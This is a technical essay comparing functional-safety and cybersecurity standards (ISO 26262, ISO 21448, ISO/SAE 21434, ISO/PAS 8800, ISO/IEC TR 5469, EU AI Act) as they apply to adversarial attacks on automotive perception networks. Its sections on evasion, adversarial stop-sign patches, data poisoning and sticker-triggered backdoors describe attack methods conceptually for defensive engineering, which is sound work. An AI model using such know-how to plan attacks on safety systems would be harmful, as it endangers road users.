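# Joint Safety and Security Engineering for Machine Learning Under Functional Safety Standards

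## Functional safety, cybersecurity and attacks on learned models

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly or failing safely. Cybersecurity engineering protects the same systems against people who set out to misuse them. The two disciplines developed separately, with their own standards and specialists. This works tolerably well for most equipment, where engineers can treat a worn relay as a safety problem and a stolen password as a security problem. It works less well for machine learning, because a learned component's behaviour comes from training on data. An attacker who manipulates the component's input or training data can make it fail dangerously even though all the hardware and code work as designed.

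For example, a car may brake automatically using a camera that sends images to a neural network. The network returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Software discards the boxes with low scores, estimates the distance to the objects in the remaining boxes, and applies the brakes if the car is about to hit someone or run a stop sign. Automatic braking for pedestrians is close to standard equipment. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a final rule from the US road safety regulator, made automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, a federal requirement for light vehicles.

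### Failures without an opponent

IEC 61508 is the parent standard of functional safety, and the standards for process plants, railways and cars (for cars, ISO 26262) adapt its approach. Its core definitions appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that offers guidance on AI in safety functions. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the car continuing towards a person it should brake for. A *safety function* is what the system does to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event, here detecting the person and braking.

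Car makers also write a *safety goal* for each hazard, a top-level requirement such as "brake in time for a pedestrian in the car's path". Each goal has an *integrity level* (SIL in general industry, ASIL in cars), which sets how rigorous development must be and how low the rate of dangerous failures has to be. Developers determine the level through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which covers what can go wrong without an attacker. For the braking camera, the level depends heavily on whether a driver still has to watch the road.

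IEC 61508 sorts failures by cause. A *random hardware failure* happens at an unpredictable time because hardware degrades, such as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell wears out. A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a cause, typically a mistake in specification or design, and recurs until someone changes the design, the production process or the procedures. Software bugs belong in this second category. The distinction is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random failure incomplete, giving the example of stray photons flipping a bit in memory that has not worn out.

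Classifying failures as random or systematic matters because engineers argue safety differently for each kind. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that chip makers have to meet numerical targets for random failures and address systematic ones through rigorous development processes. The safety consultancy exida's white paper *Random versus Systematic Failures* traces this difference to the standards committees, which left systematic failures out of the failure-rate calculation because they reasoned that a design change could fix such failures permanently.

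For random failures the arithmetic is simple. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, set out the finer sorting: a failure is safe or dangerous, and online diagnostics either detect it or leave it hidden. Let *d* be the rate of dangerous failures that a built-in check detects and *u* the rate of those it misses. The diagnostic coverage of the check is then

DC = d / (d + u).

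If a chip has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and a memory check detects 99 of them, coverage is 99% and one failure per billion hours goes undetected.

An attacker can invalidate a safety analysis by making a known hazard occur more often than the analysis assumes. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on two industrial safety standards, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature, based on experience, rises too high at most once a year. An intruder could drive it that high every day. The intruder could also block the temperature sensor, or alter the shutdown function so that it carries out only some of its actions.

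Adversarial attacks also weaken redundancy. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, inputs built to fool one model generally also fool models of a different architecture, so one attack may make both channels fail.

An attack fits the systematic category better, at least as that category is defined. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, systematic faults include design errors that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs. An input crafted by an attacker is such a combination. But the remedies for systematic faults, which include reviews, coding rules and test campaigns, are aimed at honest mistakes. They rely on the harmful combination being rare or turning up in testing, whereas an attacker deliberately searches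 for it.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to detect accidental corruption. An attacker who changes the message can also recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a message authentication code, which works similarly but depends on a secret key.

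According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider foreseeable malevolent action when they look for hazards, but leaves requirements for security policies and services outside its scope.

### Why security engineers rate feasibility

Security engineers begin with an *asset*, something of value that an attacker might target. For the braking camera, the assets include the training images, the network's trained weights, the image stream and the brake command. A *threat* is what someone could do to an asset, and an *attack path* is the series of steps an attacker takes to carry it out. A *control* is a measure that blocks one of those steps or makes it harder, such as a signature check on software updates. For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 provides the framework for this work, centered on the threat analysis and risk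 assessment (TARA).

Safety and security engineers both assess risk, but they cannot compute it the same way. In safety, risk combines the severity of harm with its likelihood, and *The Notion of Security Risk* points out that engineers would ideally like to know the expected loss. Security engineers can estimate severity well enough, but likelihood is harder to estimate. There is no population of identical attackers from which to estimate a rate, and attackers respond to money, to the defences they meet and to what others have published. An attack that nobody has tried has an observed frequency of zero, but that can change as soon as someone releases a working tool.

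Security analysts rate *attack feasibility*, which is how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack path would take. This rating is a judgement about the path, and it becomes outdated. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) describes the contest between car makers and attackers as uneven. A car maker has limited time to find and fix weaknesses before production starts, while attackers have the vehicle's whole working life and need to succeed only once. Security and safety analyses are also hard to combine because they use different units. A feasibility of "medium" cannot be added to a rate of ten failures per billion hours.

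### Attacks at run time

The reference vocabulary for attacks on learned models comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, which is voluntary guidance, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a *black-box* attack the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. An *adaptive* attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, counts as white-box.

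Attacks on learned models aim to violate integrity (causing wrong outputs), availability or privacy. A missed pedestrian is primarily an integrity failure, but attacks on availability and privacy can also contribute to one. Some availability attacks slow a model's computation, which can delay a detection until after the impact. Stealing a model violates privacy and gives the attacker the knowledge needed for a white-box attack.

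At run time the main attack is *evasion*, in which the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gives a wrong output. The formal definition needs a limit on the alteration, since anyone can hide a pedestrian by painting the whole picture black. Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an image written as a list of pixel values, and *y* its correct label, with f(x) = y. Fix a limit ε. An adversarial input is an image x + δ for which

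‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, where *t* is a label the attacker chooses. The bars stand for the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 counts how many values change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y holds for every δ within the limit.

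This must hold for every permitted version of an image, whereas ordinary testing estimates how often a model errs on average over a set of images. An image with a million values, each of which can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, has 3^1,000,000 permitted versions. Sampling them at random does not help much because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text observes, models that adversarial inputs fool are generally robust to random noise. Attackers with white-box access can instead compute which small changes raise the model's error fastest. Even with only black-box access, recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

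How well the definition describes an attack on the braking camera depends on where the alteration enters:

- A *digital* attack changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. The attacker needs access to the data, and a limit such as ε describes the attack well.
- A *physical* attack changes the scene, for instance with a printed patch on a coat or stickers on a stop sign. A patch alters a small part of the image by as much as ink allows, so a limit on area makes more sense than a limit per pixel. The pattern also has to go on working as distance, angle and light change.
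- A *sensor-level* attack disturbs the measurement itself, for example with false signals aimed at a camera or a laser range sensor.

Wooderson and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attacks using sensor spoofing and stickers on signs. According to NIST, fooling a detector is harder than fooling a classifier because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

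Real attackers may not use these mathematical methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. High robust accuracy under a small ε would give little assurance against such attacks.

### Attacks before deployment

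In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training samples. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which developers usually notice in their standard metrics. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs and barely changes those metrics. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker does not control the labels, so a reviewer who checks each label against its image may find nothing wrong.

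A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The first demonstration, in 2017, added a small patch to training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. An attacker must plant the association in training and then show the trigger at run time, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control at both stages. For the braking camera, the trigger could be a particular sticker on a rucksack. The network would miss a person carrying that rucksack but detect everyone else as well as before, so tests whose images lack the sticker would not reveal the backdoor.

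Many developers start from a pretrained model that someone else supplies and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on their own data. The supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, can tamper with the model before it arrives, and researchers have designed backdoors that survive fine-tuning of the last few layers on clean data. NIST calls robustness to this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

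### One missed pedestrian, four causes

Suppose the car fails to brake for a person on a crossing. The outcome is compatible with very different histories.

| Cause | What happened | Hardware and software | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A failed memory cell corrupts the network's weights, and the person's score drops below the threshold | Hardware is faulty | Functional safety |
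| Unusual weather | Low sun on wet snow gives an image unlike the training data | Both work as designed | Safety of the intended functionality |
| Printed patch | A pattern on the person's coat pushes the score down | Both work as designed | Cybersecurity |
| Poisoned dataset | The network has learned to ignore people who carry a certain sticker | Both work as designed; the weights carry the defect | Cybersecurity, together with whoever controls data quality |

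The first row describes the problems that functional safety mainly handles, using failure rates, memory checks and diagnostic coverage. The second is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Nothing has broken, so functional safety, read strictly, does not cover this case. Car makers handle it under a related standard, ISO 21448, which addresses the performance limits of a function that works as designed.

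The patch goes to the security team by default because it is a deliberate attack. But most of that team's controls protect data and access, and the attacker has not stolen a key or entered a network. An authentication code on the link between camera and computer, the remedy in the noisy-line example, would still verify, because the image is an accurate picture of a coat with a patch on it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes malicious inputs that break software execution, such as those that cause a buffer overflow, from those that make a model compute a wrong output while the software runs normally. It refers developers to established IT security standards for the first kind, but describes the existing standards for non-AI systems as insufficient for the second.

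The poisoned dataset is the hardest case to assign to safety or security. It appears to meet the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic fault, because the failure follows deterministically from a cause and only a change to the model removes it. A wrong label is stored identically whether an annotator made a mistake or an attacker changed it. A safety team that samples labels for errors has a fair chance of finding an annotator's repeated mistakes, but a poor chance of finding a few dozen images that an attacker chose to escape notice. The documents give little guidance on who should check for poisoning. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text covers keeping a function safe under an AI-specific attack but not controlling the attack itself.

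## Road vehicle standards on safety and security

Suppose someone sticks a printed patch on a stop sign. The neural network in the car's braking camera no longer detects the sign, and the car drives into the junction. Five documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one United Nations regulation are relevant to this event.

None of the ISO documents is law on its own. ISO 26262, on functional safety, and ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity, contain requirements that a company must meet to claim compliance. ISO 21448, on performance limits, mainly offers guidance. The other two, ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, are specifications, which have less standing than a full standard.

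### Malfunctions in ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), the volume on management, limits the standard to hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. It excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. If a detector finds 99 of 100 stop signs, the one miss is arguably part of its nominal performance. An attacker can make the detector miss any sign by putting an adversarial patch on it.

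A safety engineer could argue that a car that ignores a stop sign is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. The hazard analysis partly supports this reading because it starts from what the car does. Analysts estimate how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver or anyone else could avoid the harm. These three estimates determine the integrity level, from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D. A missed stop sign therefore gets the same safety goal and integrity level whether a cracked solder joint or a sticker caused it. However, the measures that the standard then calls for do not account for attackers.

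The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity. Companies must sustain a safety culture, and one stated objective is for that culture to promote effective communication with other disciplines related to functional safety. A two-page annex offers guidance on how functional safety and cybersecurity may interact, but it is informative, and ISO 26262 does not allow informative content to be read as a requirement. On cybersecurity, this volume therefore requires only that safety engineers communicate with the cybersecurity team, which can then learn that a missed stop sign is an ASIL-rated hazard. Another standard covers how that team responds to a patch that causes the sign to be missed.

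### Intent in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with systems that work as designed and still cause a hazard, as they can when a patch alters a road sign. Whether the standard covers an odd-looking sign depends on why it looks odd. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who looks at a phone because the braking assistant has always worked. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

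Misuse and abuse are things a user does to a system, but someone who puts an adversarial patch on a road sign is not using the car. The withdrawn first version, ISO (2019), described feature abuse as intentional alteration to the system's operation. That description does not fit either, because a patch on a sign alters nothing in the car. The exclusion therefore depends on the words "cybersecurity threats" and on the assumption that a patch counts as one.

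ISO 21448 clearly covers a stop sign bleached by the sun. It probably also covers one with a local band's sticker on it, since the band did not mean to mislead a car. It does not cover a sign on which an attacker has put a computed patch, even if the patch lowers the network's confidence score by the same amount as the sticker.

A company that tests many worn and stickered signs for ISO 21448 also gains some protection against adversarial patches, because a camera cannot record whether a sign was altered deliberately. However, robustness to random disturbances is weak evidence of robustness to a patch designed to make the system misread the sign.

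### Attackers in ISO/SAE 21434

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021) is the only one of the five documents that is mainly about attackers. ISO produced it jointly with SAE International, an association of engineers. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from concept to decommissioning, and applies to vehicle systems whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021.

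Its definitions are wide enough to cover the patch, though one of them has to be read generously. Printing a patch and sticking it on a sign counts as an attack path. A collision at a junction counts as a damage scenario, which is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. The threat scenario links the two, and it requires the attacker to compromise a property of an asset, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. As with the patched coat, the camera image is accurate, so its integrity is intact. An analyst therefore has to list the network's output as an asset and treat the missing detection as a loss of that output's integrity. The definitions allow this, but an analyst who thinks of assets as keys, messages and software may never do it.

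The definition of a weakness similarly covers any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which surely includes a network's sensitivity to patches. The five examples beneath the definition are a missing requirement, a design flaw, an implementation fault, a flawed procedure and an outdated function. A trained model that meets its specification but still fails on a patch does not obviously match any of them.

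Once the attack is on the list, the analyst rates its feasibility and its impact. The four impact categories are safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. For safety impact, ISO/SAE 21434 draws on Part 3 of the functional safety standard ISO 26262, which contains the hazard analysis and its severity classes. This is the only outside document that ISO/SAE 21434 incorporates into its requirements. Safety and security teams can therefore at least agree on the severity of a missed stop sign.

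The standard gives less help in deciding how to treat a risk, since it does not prescribe any specific technology or solution. It sets no minimum level of robust accuracy and does not require a second sensor. A company can also retain a risk and may give its reason in a "cybersecurity claim", a statement about the risk. A car maker could rate patch attacks as hard to carry out, record why it accepts the remaining risk, and leave the network unchanged. It would still need to argue, with evidence, that the risk is not unreasonable. That argument would be weakest where a tool for printing patches is already in circulation.

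Communication back to the safety team is less strictly specified than communication from it. According to the informational clause on general considerations, coordination with experts from other disciplines "can support" the analysis of specific risks, which is a suggestion rather than a requirement.

### The boundary of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is written for the engineers who choose the network's training data and architecture. These are the engineers who could make the network harder to fool. The document tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to those two standards, or to specific ones such as ISO/TS 5083.

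This inheritance matters because both parent standards leave attacks to other documents. ISO/PAS 8800's scope lists three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A patched sign leads to an output insufficiency in the plain sense, since the network's output is wrong. But the scope, introduction and table of contents do not mention cybersecurity or attacks. A table in the introduction shows how the document relates to five other publications on AI safety, but does not include ISO/SAE 21434.

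The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) listed Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the parts it tailored. It did not list Part 2, which contains the annex on cybersecurity. The published introduction refers only to "relevant clauses" of the series. The draft's annex on development measures has headings for "Robust learning" and for out-of-distribution data, but the first heading does not make clear whether "robust" means resistant to rain and sensor noise or resistant to an adversary.

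*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a driving function and lists the inputs that the document recommends for AI safety requirements: functional requirements, safety requirements allocated to the AI system, definitions of the input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. The list does not include the results of a threat analysis. An attack found by the security team could still reach the people who train the network as an allocated safety requirement, but only after a safety engineer has turned it into one.

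ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, sits above these standards and covers the design, verification and validation of automated vehicles. It "outlines cybersecurity considerations", but an outline is hardly a method for testing a detector against adversarial patches. The online knowledge base Connected Automated Driving lists its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, as *Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, though one should not read much into the change of title. The AI annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800, so it probably has the same boundary.

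The table compares the patched sign with the sun-bleached one.

| Document | Sign bleached by the sun | Sign with an adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Outside scope, as nominal performance | **Passed on** through contact with the cybersecurity team |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Covered | **Passed on** as a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Outside scope, as nobody attacked anything | **Covered** as a risk to assess, with no set technical measure |
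| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Covered | **Dropped**: its overview of related documents has no link to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Covered | **Covered in outline** at most |

The cybersecurity team is therefore formally responsible for the adversarial patch, but it can do little alone because the remedy lies in the network or in another sensor. Resistance to the patch becomes a safety requirement only if someone transfers the finding from the cybersecurity documents to the safety documents. ISO 26262's duty to communicate makes this transfer possible but does not determine the outcome.

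### What UN Regulation 155 makes mandatory

ISO/SAE 21434 is not legally mandatory, but ISO says regulatory pressure is increasingly making it a de facto requirement. Much of that pressure comes from UN Regulation No. 155. WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the regulation in June 2020 (NCC Group, 2025).

Countries that apply the regulation approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it. To get approval, a manufacturer must hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, treat and monitor cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must also show that it has assessed the risks and taken proportionate measures against them. The European Union has applied these rules to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Under the separate US system, manufacturers certify their own cars.

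The regulation thus requires manufacturers to manage risk but does not prescribe a method. Following ISO/SAE 21434 is a convenient way for a manufacturer to show that its processes are in order. For the patched stop sign, the legal duty applies once the manufacturer's own assessment includes the attack, because the manufacturer must then treat the risk or justify what remains. The regulation sets no minimum robust accuracy for a neural network, so the approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's analysis is good enough. This is difficult if the authority's experts know less about neural networks than about vehicle communication networks.

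### Assurance levels compared with ASILs

Vehicle security engineers want something comparable to an ASIL, which governs both rigour and failure rates. The draft ISO/SAE PAS 8475 divides these functions between two new ratings. The cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) scales the rigour of the engineering work. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) specifies how hard an attack should be once the controls are in place.

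CALs first appeared in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434. The new draft has three, called basic, intermediate and advanced, according to *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025), which comes from the group writing the draft. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that engineers determine a CAL for each cybersecurity goal from the impact of the related threat and the attack vector. The requirements under that goal inherit its CAL, just as safety requirements inherit an ASIL, and each component must meet the highest CAL among its requirements. All requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 still apply at every CAL.

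Lightman explains that the CAL does not follow the risk rating because risk can change over time and the level should be based on stable factors. This is sensible for attacks on learned models, whose feasibility ratings soon go out of date. But the attack vector, which describes how an attacker reaches the system, such as through a network or by physical access, is a poor fit for the patch. The person with the patch touches only the sign and never comes near the car's electronics. An engineer who classifies this as physical access because the attacker must be there in person may rate it like an attack that requires breaking into each vehicle, even though one sticker affects every vulnerable car that passes.

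The two scales look most alike in the rules for independent assessment. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, sets the rule in ISO 26262 beside a proposal for cybersecurity:

| Assessment | Safety level | Proposed security level |
|---|---|---|
| Not required | ASIL A | CAL1 |
| Recommended; if it takes place, by a different person | ASIL B | None |
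| Required, by someone outside the team | ASIL C | CAL2 |
| Required, by someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority | ASIL D | CAL3 |

ASIL D sets a numerical target for hardware failures. CAL3, despite its resemblance to an ASIL, only gives grounds for confidence that people did the security work thoroughly. A neural network developed under a CAL3 process could still have poor robust accuracy if nobody set a requirement for it.

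TAF comes closer to measuring resistance to attack. In Lightman's example, a customer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks for "TAF 1" on the communication path. The supplier's measures must then bring attack feasibility down to medium, and the customer does not have to reveal the rest of its architecture. A car maker could in principle ask a camera supplier to meet a TAF level for adversarial patches. The supplier would then have to show that finding a working patch takes a certain amount of time, skill and equipment. TAF is also defined only in an informative annex, so no one has to use it.

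The draft's examples of verification activities also suggest that it was written with conventional software and hardware in mind. The list in Wooderson's presentation includes penetration testing, fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed inputs), static analysis and formal methods for hardware. None of the eleven entries measures how a trained model performs under adversarial inputs. Penetration testing could include this, since ISO/SAE 21434 defines it as mimicking real-world attacks, but testers would need printed patches designed to fool the model as well as their usual tools.

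### Where comparative studies disagree

Researchers who compare these documents agree that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for machine learning, but disagree about how far ISO/PAS 8800 fills the gap. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) gives the most favourable account, presenting ISO/PAS 8800 as the document that fills it.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late in the process. The specification assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper argues that no such breakdown exists for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. If this is right for ordinary errors, the objection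 is even stronger for attacks, which have no known rate.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, with recommendations for redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, but concludes that the standards still do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. The paper credits ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, rather than ISO/PAS 8800, with explicitly identifying adversarial vulnerabilities.

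The same paper states that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. This may be true of the exact term, but it does not mean that ISO 21448 leaves out the technology. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 cites an annex of ISO 21448 as a source of concepts, which ISO/PAS 8800 extends for machine learning.

Part of the disagreement is about which gap is meant. The two 2025 papers are concerned with the safety of AI in general, and a specification can do well on that measure without covering attacks. The 2026 comparison has "safety and security" in its heading, but none of the seven documents it discusses is a vehicle cybersecurity standard. *Bridging the Gaps* (Bastos, Castelo Branco and Oliveira, 2025) compares the two standards that matter most for the stop sign, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262, with machine learning in autonomous vehicles.

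### Revisions under way in late 2026

PAS 8475 is behind schedule. Lightman gave early 2026 as the publication target, but the German standards body DIN still lists the July 2026 edition of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026) as a draft. Once published, a specification of this type is valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three.

The next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is unlikely to appear before 2029. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work to start in 2026 and last at least three years. The joint working group has decided to keep the standard's scope and structure. It plans to add guidance on threat analysis, with at least two worked examples, and to incorporate a report on verification and validation that is now in preparation. Machine learning is not among the roadmap's major themes, but a worked example about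 a perception network would fit within the plan and might help more with the stop sign case than a new clause would.

ISO 26262 is closer to a new edition. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics for the third edition and forecast its release for 2027 at the earliest. The vote on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, opened on October 14, 2026 and runs for twelve weeks. The draft is still limited to malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. Part 2, which contains the cybersecurity annex, is also under revision.

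The revision of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, which leaves years for changes. So far the draft scope excludes cybersecurity threats, as the 2022 edition does.

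## Cross-sector standards and the EU AI Act on adversarial robustness

The vehicle standards leave adversarial patches mostly to the cybersecurity team. Standards bodies and lawmakers who write for all sectors face the same problem and have addressed it through both functional safety and security. The functional safety committees produced a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and are now drafting its successor. The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies have published one standard on AI security and are drafting another.

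### Clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers attacks in clause 8.5. The Bureau of Indian Standards text is identical. For inputs that make sound software compute a wrong answer, the clause's aim is only to keep the function safe during an attack.

For the patched stop sign, this means engineers should try to ensure that the car still stops, rather than try to prevent anyone from patching a sign. The clause's general remedy is a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety problem. But a network that misses a patched sign reports no error, so the supervision function can help only if it has another source of information about the sign, such as a map.

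Two notes in the clause go further and describe the properties that protect a system from malicious inputs as "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. Neither note gives an argument for this. One refers readers elsewhere for more on AI-specific threats, and the other leaves the matter to higher-level decisions about whether the system is suitable.

The likeliest meaning is that a network hardened against attacks becomes less accurate on ordinary images, an effect that experiments have measured. Some invented figures show why this could matter. Suppose an ordinary network misses 1% of normal stop signs and 90% of patched ones, while a hardened network misses 2% of normal signs and 40% of patched ones. If *p* is the share of signs that carry a patch, the hardened network misses fewer signs overall only when

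0.02(1 − p) + 0.4p < 0.01(1 − p) + 0.9p,

which means that *p* must exceed about 2%. Hardly any road has that many patched signs, so a safety engineer who counts expected failures would choose the ordinary network. A security engineer would object that attackers pick their signs, and would pick the one at the worst junction.

The notes could also refer to interference during training. According to a clause on verification elsewhere in the same document, engineers usually design mitigations not to affect each other so that they can check each one separately. This does not work for a trained model, because data added to reduce one risk also changes how the model handles the others. A team that adds adversarial images to the training set may therefore have to repeat its tests for snow, glare and darkness.

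A third possible conflict is over how the system should respond to a suspected attack. Security engineers often block suspicious inputs, but a car that discards suspicious camera frames may fail to detect pedestrians. The conflict depends on the machine. Stopping a robot arm whenever its camera image looks odd is safe, though inconvenient, but a car on a motorway has no equally simple safe state.

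None of this shows a contradiction in the strict sense, which would mean that no system can have both properties. Proving that would require showing that every model that resists attacks well enough fails its safety target on ordinary inputs, and that no second sensor could make up the difference. The clause itself contains some evidence against the claim, because it lists hardware failures and input noise as other things that can noticeably shift a model's output. A model that is less sensitive to small changes would therefore be somewhat safer even if nobody attacked it. The wording "in tension, for some models and some responses" would be easier to defend.

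The clause's practical advice is better. It advises developers to evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety before deciding whether to add countermeasures and how many. This evaluation covers the whole installation, including the camera and the pre-processing, since these strongly affect whether an attack is possible. It also compares the possible attackers with the possible victims. If only the possible attackers could get hurt, the clause accepts that leaving out protection is appropriate in some cases.

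That last rule clearly does not apply to the stop sign, where the victims are strangers. It might apply to a fenced robot cell that only one technician enters. Even there, a machine safety engineer could reasonably object, because workers are known to bypass guards to save time, and employers still have to protect them.

The clause also warns against trusting defences too easily. Developers can train on adversarial images, combine several models (which does not always help) or alter each input at random, for example by resizing or compressing it. For random alterations, the clause calls for tests against what is effectively an adaptive attack, one that optimises its pattern over many possible alterations so that the pattern still works after most of them. The clause covers input detectors and the protection of training data more briefly.

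However, the technical report does not require any of this. As the certification company Nemko explains, technical reports offer informative guidance and best practice, not mandatory requirements. Clause 8.5 never uses "shall", the verb that marks a requirement in ISO and IEC documents. An assessor can ask whether a developer has considered the clause but cannot find that the developer failed to conform to it.

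### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

The successor is a three-part technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements on the properties, risk factors, methods and architectures for AI in functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 on April 11, 2026. A committee draft comes fairly early in the process, so the content of Part 3 can still change.

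Adversarial robustness does not look likely to become a requirement. The abstract of Part 1 does not mention attacks. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body about Part 2, says only that the part will include "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". BSI uses the same sentence in another notice for the series. Part 1 could still require some form of robustness as one of its "properties", but it is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and one of these, IEC 61508, leaves security requirements to other documents.

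The drafting group's membership may help explain this. BSI describes a joint working group of experts from the AI and functional safety committees, and does not mention the committee that writes ISO/IEC's security standards. Such a group can describe how an attack might make a function unsafe, but is less likely to specify how difficult the attack must be to carry out.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

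The European Commission's *Article 15* is an online edition of the AI Act's provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its first paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of all three properties throughout their life. Many safety components could not comply if resistance to attack and safe performance were incompatible. The word "appropriate" leaves room for a trade-off, but a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) cannot ignore either resistance to attack or safe performance.

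Two later paragraphs separate accidents from attacks:

- Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The system must be "as resilient as possible" against them, for instance through redundancy or a fail-safe plan.
- Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

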